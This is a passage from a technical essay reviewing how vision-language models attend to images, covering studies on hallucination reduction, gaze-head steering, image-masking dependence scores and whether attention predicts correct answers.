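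Hallucinated mentions became rarer in all eight models under IKOD, and not because the descriptions got shorter. Yang and colleagues chose the weight of the second prediction for each model family on POPE, so the gain on POPE isn't an independent test. The description results are more convincing because they used the same weights. But accuracy fell on general questions, and LLaVA-OneVision mentioned 59.7% of the real objects instead of 65.7%, even though its descriptions grew from 214 words to 327.

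It is less clear that the extra image attention caused the improvement, because IKOD also makes the model's stored record of its own text less precise. When Yang and colleagues used the tokens that attended most to the image as anchors, image attention at hallucinated mentions rose by 2.4 percentage points and the hallucination rate fell from 10.1% to 8.4%. With the usual anchors, attention rose by 6.2 points and the rate fell to 8.0%. Most of the improvement thus came with well under half of the extra attention. Diminishing returns from attention or the change to the stored text might explain this.

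Other variants show that the text matters. Merging only the end of the prompt left the hallucination rate at 10.3%, while merging only the generated text lowered it to 7.9%. These results fit dilution, but they would also fit if a model's earlier words make it more likely to mention objects that often appear together, such as people on a street. Keeping the usual anchors but deleting the other text tokens, instead of averaging them in, gave a rate of 9.2% with the same number of text entries.

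A small change to the method could help distinguish between the two explanations. Adding $\ln|D|$ to a merged entry's score gives the entry roughly the weight of all the tokens it replaces. In the example above, the merged entry would then add 6 to the denominator, close to the original 7, and the image's share would be 0.33. The text would be just as blurred, but image attention would barely rise. If hallucinations still became rarer, the blurring would be responsible.

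### Showing the image again

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied three models trained to reason at length about images. They interrupted the reasoning at commas, full stops and line breaks and made the models answer immediately. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two sets of questions that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy rose with more reasoning, then fell to more than 2% below its peak.

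Researchers suspected "visual forgetting", in which a long chain of reasoning makes a model disregard the image, and tried two remedies at four roughly evenly spaced points. Visual replay inserts the image again, and a focus prompt inserts a sentence such as "I have to look back". Both made attention to the image jump in the one response the researchers plotted. Averaged over models and benchmarks, replay scored about 1.5% above ordinary reasoning, and focus prompts helped less.

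Tian and colleagues conclude that visual forgetting is the fundamental cause of the problem. The experiment doesn't establish that, because each replay also adds hundreds of image tokens, which raises the image's share of attention even in a head that attends equally to all tokens. In the earlier example with 600 image tokens, 100 prompt tokens and 700 generated ones, four more copies of the image would raise its share from 0.43 to 0.79.

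A copy of the image inserted partway through the reasoning could also improve the answer even if the model was already attending enough to the original. The causal mask prevents the original image tokens from incorporating any of the reasoning that follows them, but the copy's tokens can combine the picture with the reasoning so far.

Focus prompts are a cleaner test than replay in one respect: they add no image tokens, so the jump in attention has to come from the new queries. But a prompt to look back at the image may also lead the model to recheck its argument. Comparing focus prompts with prompts to recheck the argument, and replayed images with blank images of the same size, would show how much of each gain depends on the picture.

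### Steering a small set of heads

The interventions so far raise attention to the image as a whole. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, instead chose which part of the image a few heads attend to. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. They measured how much attention each of the model's 1,152 heads gave to the panel being asked about and kept the 100 heads with the highest average. When the model described a strip freely, the attention of these "gaze heads" moved from panel to panel along with the generated text.

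To steer the model, they added a very large bonus to the scores of one panel's tokens in those heads and an equally large penalty to the other panels. They then asked what was happening in the strip. Another language model judged which panel each answer described:

| Heads steered | Answers that describe the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| Random other heads | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

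Steering every head brought the score below chance (16.7%) because the model stopped producing coherent text. The comparison with random heads rules out that any disturbance of this size would have the same effect.

Steering also worked partway through a response. Gandikota and Bau switched the chosen panel every 50 tokens, in a shuffled order, and the model's descriptions closely followed that order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The model still numbered its descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the heads apparently controlled the content but not the structure of the text. On ordinary photographs, steering these heads towards a chosen object made the model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for steering other heads.

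Gandikota and Bau state that they leave attention to text untouched, but an unlimited bonus before the softmax would draw all of a head's attention away from the text. Their appendix instead describes moving only the attention that the image already has. Only this version keeps the image's total share of attention constant, so only this version shows that where attention goes within the image can determine the answer on its own.

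The method's best result was between 62.7% and 72.9% in six other models, but only 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5-13B, 35.3% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 8.3% in Bunny-3B. The last three all had a fixed image encoder during multimodal training, which Gandikota and Bau suggest may explain the lower results.

In a follow-up, *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the same model for the letter inside a named shape, such as a star, in a strip of panels. This time they chose heads by their effect on the answer instead of by their attention. When they replaced the queries of the top 32 heads with queries from a run that pointed to another panel, the model gave that panel's letter 74.0% of the time. The rate was 64.2% with the original top 100 heads, which were chosen by attention, so the heads that attend most to the right place aren't necessarily the ones with the most influence.

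They then blocked the 32 heads from attending to the image, and 88.2% of the answers stayed the same. Tokens between the shape's name and the start of the answer had already picked up the letter from the image. When they blocked that route as well, only 2.6% of the answers stayed the same. Those heads could redirect the answer, but the model usually didn't need their access to the image, so low image attention in them wouldn't by itself explain a wrong letter.

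## Testing whether attention predicts dependence on the image and correct answers

Blocking or boosting attention changes what the researcher has measured. Researchers can instead leave attention unchanged, use another method to identify which words depended on the image, and check whether image attention was high when the model generated those words. They also compare image attention between right and wrong answers. The two comparisons can disagree, because a wrong answer can depend on the image as much as a right one.

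### Scoring each token by masking the image

*Faithful-MR1* (2026), which describes a training method for visual reasoning, scores dependence by comparing two versions of the picture. The model first answers a question normally. The software then masks the regions that the question is about and runs the finished response through the model twice, once with each version. At every position $t$ this gives two probability distributions over the next token, $p_t$ with the original picture and $\tilde{p}_t$ with the masked one. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

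$$D_t = \sum_v p_t(v) \ln\frac{p_t(v)}{\tilde{p}_t(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and the score is zero if masking changes nothing. Suppose that after "The fruit in the image is", the model gives "strawberry" a probability of 0.90, "apple" 0.05 and everything else 0.05. With the strawberry masked, these probabilities become 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. Treating everything else as one word, the score is 0.90 ln 9 + 0.05 ln 0.1 + 0.05 ln 0.125, or 1.76. For the word "fruit", which the model can copy from the instruction, masking might only lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.97, and the score would be about 0.002.

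A simpler score takes the log-probability of the token the model wrote, given the original picture, and subtracts the token's log-probability given the masked picture. For "strawberry" that is ln 0.90 − ln 0.10, or 2.20. A negative score means the picture made the word less likely. The divergence is never negative, so it shows that the picture affected the prediction but not whether it made the word more or less likely.

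Masked pixels never reach the image encoder, so neither the question's tokens nor the neighbouring image tokens can pass on information about them, as they often can when only attention is blocked. But the rest of the picture may still reveal the answer, for instance if the strawberry sits in a field of strawberry plants. The score also depends on who drew the regions. In *Faithful-MR1*, Google's Gemini-3-Flash drew them with access to the correct answer, and a word that depends on something outside its boxes would get a low score.

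Because the response stays fixed, a token can score low even when the image contributed to it indirectly. If the model has already written "strawberry" and later adds that the fruit is red, "red" may score close to zero because the earlier word is enough to predict it. The image still contributed to "red" through "strawberry", several tokens earlier.

*Faithful-MR1* connects these scores to attention through a ratio:

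$$g = \frac{\text{mean attention to the image at high-scoring tokens}}{\text{mean attention to the image at the other tokens}}$$

During training, a response gets a bonus if its answer is correct and $g$ is above 2. Adding the bonus raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over seven benchmarks from 49.2 to 51.3. In the 3-billion-parameter model, weighting the bonus too heavily made answers less consistent across variants of the same problem than using no bonus.

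These results suggest that attention at image-dependent words is worth encouraging. They don't show how well attention predicts dependence in an ordinary model, because the paper uses $g$ as a reward and doesn't report its value before training. Dilution alone can also raise the ratio above 1 if the image-dependent words come early.

A more direct test would correlate, within each response, each token's masking score with the image's attention share at the step that produced that token. That share is in the attention row for the previous token. Comparing only tokens at similar positions would remove most of the effect of dilution.

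### Finding the regions a word needs

A masking score can show that a word depended on a region of the image, but someone has to choose that region first. EAGLE, a method from 2025, searches for the region. It needs only the probability that the model gives the word when parts of the image are missing, not attention weights or gradients.

The search divides the picture into regions and greedily builds a small set of them, adding the region that helps most at each stage. With a good set, the word should remain probable when the model is given only those regions and become improbable when it is given everything except them.

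Both conditions matter when the picture contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a photograph shows two strawberries. Hiding either one leaves the score for "strawberry" at 0.88, so a method that hides one region at a time would rate both as unimportant. Hiding both lowers the score to 0.12. A search for a set of regions can find the pair, because one strawberry is enough to support the word but both must be hidden to lower its score much.

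Ranking 50 regions greedily means testing 50 sets, then 49, and so on, for a total of 1,275 sets, with two runs of the model for each. That is practical for a few words of interest but not for every token of a long response. Attention takes far less computation to measure, so it makes sense to use the greedy search to check attention maps on a sample. If the regions a word depends on also receive high attention, that is some evidence that attention is a useful measure for that model and that kind of word.

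### Hiding the words that attended to the evidence

In long responses, the answer may depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning on the picture. *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a pilot study of the first of these links, using 1,429 responses to 200 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

For each question, they gave the model the correct option letter and recorded which image patches it attended to while processing that letter, in one layer near the middle. They called the 20% of patches with the most attention the "relevant region". For each reasoning token in a response, they then measured the fraction of image attention that went to this region, correctly using the attention row for the previous token. Finally, they hid the 15% of reasoning tokens with the highest fractions from all later tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the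 model's original answer fell.

They repeated this with equal numbers of other tokens. The table compares the effect of hiding the high-attention tokens with the effect of hiding each alternative:

| Tokens hidden for comparison | Cohen's d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest attention to the region | 0.96 | 0.87 to 1.05 |
| Random | 1.01 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Matched for position | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.94 |

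Cohen's d here is the average paired difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences followed a normal curve, 0.85 would mean that hiding the high-attention tokens did more damage in about 80% of cases. Cohen's d doesn't measure how much the answer's probability fell.

The matched tokens were on average at almost the same point in the response, so position explains little of the gap. The kind of word might explain more. A number or an object's name probably matters more to the answer than a comma, and this might be true regardless of what the token attended to. Also matching the tokens by part of speech would help settle this.

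The pilot also defines relevance by the model's own attention in one layer, not by human judgment. It measures where attention goes within the image, so it doesn't test whether the image's total share of attention matters. Because the experiment hides words from the response, it shows that the answer relied on those words, but not whether the image influenced them. Masking the image region and scoring the same words would test that.

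The effect appeared in both correct and incorrect responses, so attention to the region seems to mark words that an answer depends on, whether or not the answer is correct.

### Choosing heads by their attention

Attention statistics can also pick out the heads that an answer depends on. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, looked for heads that gave image tokens a lot of attention relative to the average token and kept that attention in a small part of the picture. They selected 5 such heads in every layer of two models, and 10 in every layer of a third, and cut them off from the image while the model answered questions about writing in photographs. The table shows accuracy in percent:

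| Heads cut off from the image | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 86.9 | 90.4 |
| Random | 83.4 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| Least image attention | 87.0 | 87.5 | 90.3 |
| High and concentrated image attention | 24.3 | 40.5 | 42.3 |

This is one of the clearer cases of attention predicting dependence on the image, because the researchers cut off the same number of heads each time. Some of the difference must come from the amount of image attention removed, which is largest for the selected heads. Cutting off heads with equally high but scattered image attention would show whether concentration also contributes.

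### Measuring a prediction with AUROC

Whether attention predicts *correct* answers needs a different kind of measure. The usual one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{incorrect}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{incorrect}})$$

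If three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones have 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off between "trust" and "don't trust", and it doesn't change if correct answers become more common, as long as the scores within each group stay the same.

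### The shape of attention

The near-zero correlations that Mann and colleagues report are for the entropy of the attention map over the image, which is low when a few patches receive most of the attention, and for the number of separate clusters in the strongest attention. Across 3,090 items, both 95% confidence intervals lie between −0.05 and 0.04, so even the strongest correlation in those intervals would be too weak to help judge a single answer.

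Their examples suggest why. In about 15% of the LLaVA-1.5 failures they examined, attention was sharply focused on the right object. For example, when asked whether there was a chair, the model attended to the chair but answered no. Attention was scattered in about 22% of correct cases, but most of these questions were about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, so scattered attention seems reasonable. Pooling questions that call for different attention patterns could hide a relationship within one type of question, so it would be worth repeating the test for each type.

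Mann and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that learn from labelled examples to predict whether an answer is correct. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of attention clusters | 0.501 |
| Entropy of attention | 0.504 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 |
| Probe on attention in all 32 layers | 0.725 |
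| Agreement among 10 sampled answers | 0.784 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the best layer | 0.956 |

The hidden state predicts correctness much better than attention does, but I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the gap. The attention probe has 18,432 inputs and the POPE set has only 1,000 questions, so the probe may well have fitted noise and missed some of the predictive information in attention. The hidden-state probe reached only 0.738 on PaliGemma, so its advantage in LLaVA-1.5 may not hold for every model.

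Yes-or-no questions allow a shortcut, too. For example, a model might be asked 1,000 of them, half about objects that are present, and answer yes for all 500 present objects and 200 of the absent ones. All its errors would then be yeses, and a probe that only checks whether the model answered no would reach an AUROC of 0.69 without any information about the picture. The hidden state surely encodes whether the model is about to answer yes or no, and attention may encode it too. Testing the probes only on the yes answers would remove the shortcut.

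This is consistent with the loss of 8.2 and 11.3 points when Mann and colleagues masked the most attended patches. Suppose a model attends to the chair in every question about a chair and still gets a fifth of them wrong. Masking the chair would lower the model's accuracy, but its attention wouldn't predict which answers are right, because it attends to the chair either way. The size of the loss is harder to interpret, because they don't report the loss from masking random patches.

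The study also provides little evidence about how attention changes across generation steps, because it averages the attention map over all answer tokens and a POPE answer is usually a single word. These measures would not show whether the share of attention on the image collapsed halfway through a long response, or failed to peak at a word that depended on the image.

### Attention to the right region

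Entropy is low whether attention focuses sharply on the relevant sign or on the wrong one. To distinguish these cases, Peng and colleagues used boxes around the relevant text for 1,450 questions from TextVQA. They divided the mean attention per token inside the box by the mean over the whole image, as Chung and colleagues did for captions. In all the models they plotted, correct answers had a higher ratio than incorrect ones.

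They don't say how well the ratio separates the two groups, and a clear difference in averages can still be a poor predictor. If both groups follow normal curves with the same standard deviation, and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 correct and 450 incorrect answers, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would be highly significant, but the AUROC would be just 0.56. Matching the attention probe's 0.725 would take a difference of about 0.85.

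As with hallucinated mentions, the difficulty of the image might also explain the result, since a blurred or tiny sign may attract less attention and be harder to read. Comparing several answers to the same question would hold the image constant.

Peng and colleagues also found that prompting a model to reason step by step lowered both the ratio and accuracy compared with prompting it to answer directly. They conclude that models lose focus during reasoning, but they measured attention at the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. A model about to explain itself may not need the answer's location for its first word, and it could still find the sign later. To support their conclusion, they would have to measure the ratio throughout the response.

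*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked at the same kind of region but stressed the opposite result. In the deeper layers, the evidence received more attention per token than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, the model attended to the relevant part of the image but answered with a "nano receiver" that wasn't in the image. Liu and colleagues suggest that those words often appeared next to "Logitech" in its training text.

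The two findings are compatible. Peng and colleagues' comparison and Liu and colleagues' would both hold if the evidence got three times the average attention in correct answers and twice the average in incorrect ones. Attention to the evidence would then be common in incorrect answers, but somewhat lower than in correct ones.

I think the phrase "seeing but not believing" claims a little more than the data support. A model can attend to the right line of a receipt and misread a digit, which is a failure of seeing. Mann and colleagues describe a similar case where the attention map had three clusters for three baseball players, but LLaVA-1.5 answered "Four" with a confidence of 0.92. We can't tell from the map or the answer whether the model miscounted or had the right number and lost it.

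Liu and colleagues also report AUROC values, up to 0.85 with the best layers, but these measure how well attention locates evidence in the image, not whether it predicts correct answers. An AUROC of 0.85 means that a random patch of evidence gets more attention than a random patch of background 85% of the time.

Their method then darkens the parts of the picture that received little attention, and the model answers the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 69.3% to 75.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 69.3% to 75.3% for Gemma3-27B. This supports the idea that the evidence was already available to the models, though darkening the background also removes distractions before the image encoder processes the picture. The researchers had trouble extracting LLaVA-NeXT-7B's attention and used Qwen2.5-VL's map instead, so that model's gain from 38.5% to 49.6%, the largest, is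 not evidence about its own attention.

### Stating a fact and using it

The gap between finding evidence and using it also shows up in the text of responses. For 788 responses to geometry and other maths problems, *Faithful-MR1* had Gemini list the facts that a solver must read from the figure. Gemini then judged whether each response stated those facts correctly, and whether the stated facts actually entered the derivation:

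| Model | Facts stated correctly | Stated facts that were used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6% | 49.4% | 41.8% |
| Vision-R1-7B | 70.2% | 54.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 63.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with *Faithful-MR1* | 61.3% | 66.7% | 45.1% |

In one problem, Vision-SR1 correctly stated that an angle was 55° but then used 125°. High image attention while the model wrote "55°" would not have helped predict the answer.

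The paper argues that using facts matters more for accuracy than stating them. The third row doesn't fit that argument well, since the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B used its facts more often than either model above it but had by far the lowest accuracy. Reasoning ability clearly matters too, and an attention measure can't be expected to capture it.

### Following attention through the response

The pilot by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to testing whether attention over time predicts correctness. At every token, they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's attention map over the image and a reference map, which the model had produced when given the correct letter. The divergence is zero for identical maps and at most ln 2. They divided each response into 20 positions. Correct responses were closer to the reference map at all 20, and the gap between correct and incorrect responses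 was largest at the last token.

When they shuffled the patches of the reference map, the gap nearly vanished. The result therefore depends on which patches receive attention, not only on how concentrated the attention is. This fits the contrast between entropy and region measures.

The large gap at the end may only reflect similar text, though. The reference map comes from the model processing the correct letter inside its answer tags, and a correct response ends by writing that same letter. Because similar text should produce similar attention, the final tokens of correct responses would be closer to the reference even if the picture no longer mattered. The earlier positions are better evidence. Zheng and colleagues report average differences but no AUROC for single responses. The measure also can't be used to warn a user about an error in advance, because the reference requires the correct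 answer.

They also used the signal in training, rewarding tokens whose attention maps were closer to the reference. The average over six benchmarks rose to 73.5, compared with 71.0 for ordinary reinforcement learning. It was 70.5 with a shuffled reference and 68.9 with a reference from a wrong answer. We would expect this ordering if the location of attention carries useful information. On two other models the gain was below one point, which could be chance because the listed settings include only one training seed.

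### When a document contradicts the picture

Errors are easier to interpret when their source is known. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) gave four models a photograph and a short document that sometimes named the wrong object, colour or position. If a model repeats the document's false claim, the text suggested that error.

They then test whether low attention to the image predicts that the model follows the text. They measure the visual share at the step that produces the first word of the answer, dividing the attention on the image by the total attention on the image and the text after it. This leaves out the tokens before the image, so the first marker doesn't distort the share. The true and false documents differ only in the claimed answer, so dilution is unlikely to explain a difference between them. They again score the prediction with AUROC, using "followed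 the text" as the outcome instead of "incorrect".

To interpret any such score, we need to know how often a model that repeats the document is actually following it. A model might say "dog" because it tends to say that word regardless of its inputs. Basavaraj and Chandel therefore paired the items so that in one the photograph shows a dog and the document says cat, and in the other it is the reverse. A model that answers "dog" both times isn't consistently following either source.

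| Model | Correct answers abandoned when the document is false | Pairs with the same answer both times | Weight of text relative to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 34.8% | 32.8% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.9% | 35.0% | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 62.3% | 40.6% | 1.23 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 71.4% | 27.9% | 1.32 |

In about a third of the pairs, one answer matches the document and the other matches the picture, so a simple test would count about half of these answers as following the text. If attention failed to predict them, that would be only weak evidence against it as a predictor. It would be fairer to test the prediction only on pairs where the model followed the same source twice.

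The last column comes from a measure of dependence that doesn't use attention at all. Basavaraj and Chandel calculated the log-odds of the document's claim against the picture's answer under four conditions: with both sources, with the picture alone, with the document and a blank image, and with a blank image and no document. After subtracting the last of these from the other three, they fitted

$$y = w_I x_I + w_T x_T$$

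where $y$ is the log-odds with both sources, $x_I$ with the picture alone and $x_T$ with the document alone. A model that combined independent evidence ideally would have both weights equal to 1. The table gives $w_T/w_I$, so the two LLaVA models give text too much weight relative to the picture, and InternVL3 gives it too little.

Relying on the text isn't always a mistake. If the photograph is badly blurred, $x_I$ is close to zero and the model should follow the document, so a low visual share would accompany a reasonable decision. An attention measure may therefore be good at predicting which source the model depends on and still be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

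### Changing the picture when the model says it will look again

Jin and colleagues counted a model's statements about rechecking the image, but those counts can't show whether the model actually rechecks it. VisualSwap, a test from 2026, changes the image just as the model generates a statement that it will look again. If the test replaces a strawberry with a pear at that moment, a model that rechecks the image should mention the pear, or at least stop calling the object a strawberry.

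An attention plot alone could be misleading here. The image's share of attention might rise sharply when the model writes "let me check the image", and the model might still describe the strawberry. It would then have attended to the image again without its next words depending on what the image now showed.

Failure to detect the change wouldn't prove that the model didn't use the new picture, either. The response already says "strawberry", and any stored text tokens computed before the swap may still carry information about the old image. The pear may therefore have influenced the model without changing its answer. One control would show the pear from the start, to confirm that the model can recognise it. Another would make the same swap at a point where the model has made no announcement. If the model detects the pear equally often with and without the announcement, then the announcement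 doesn't help us predict when the model uses the image.
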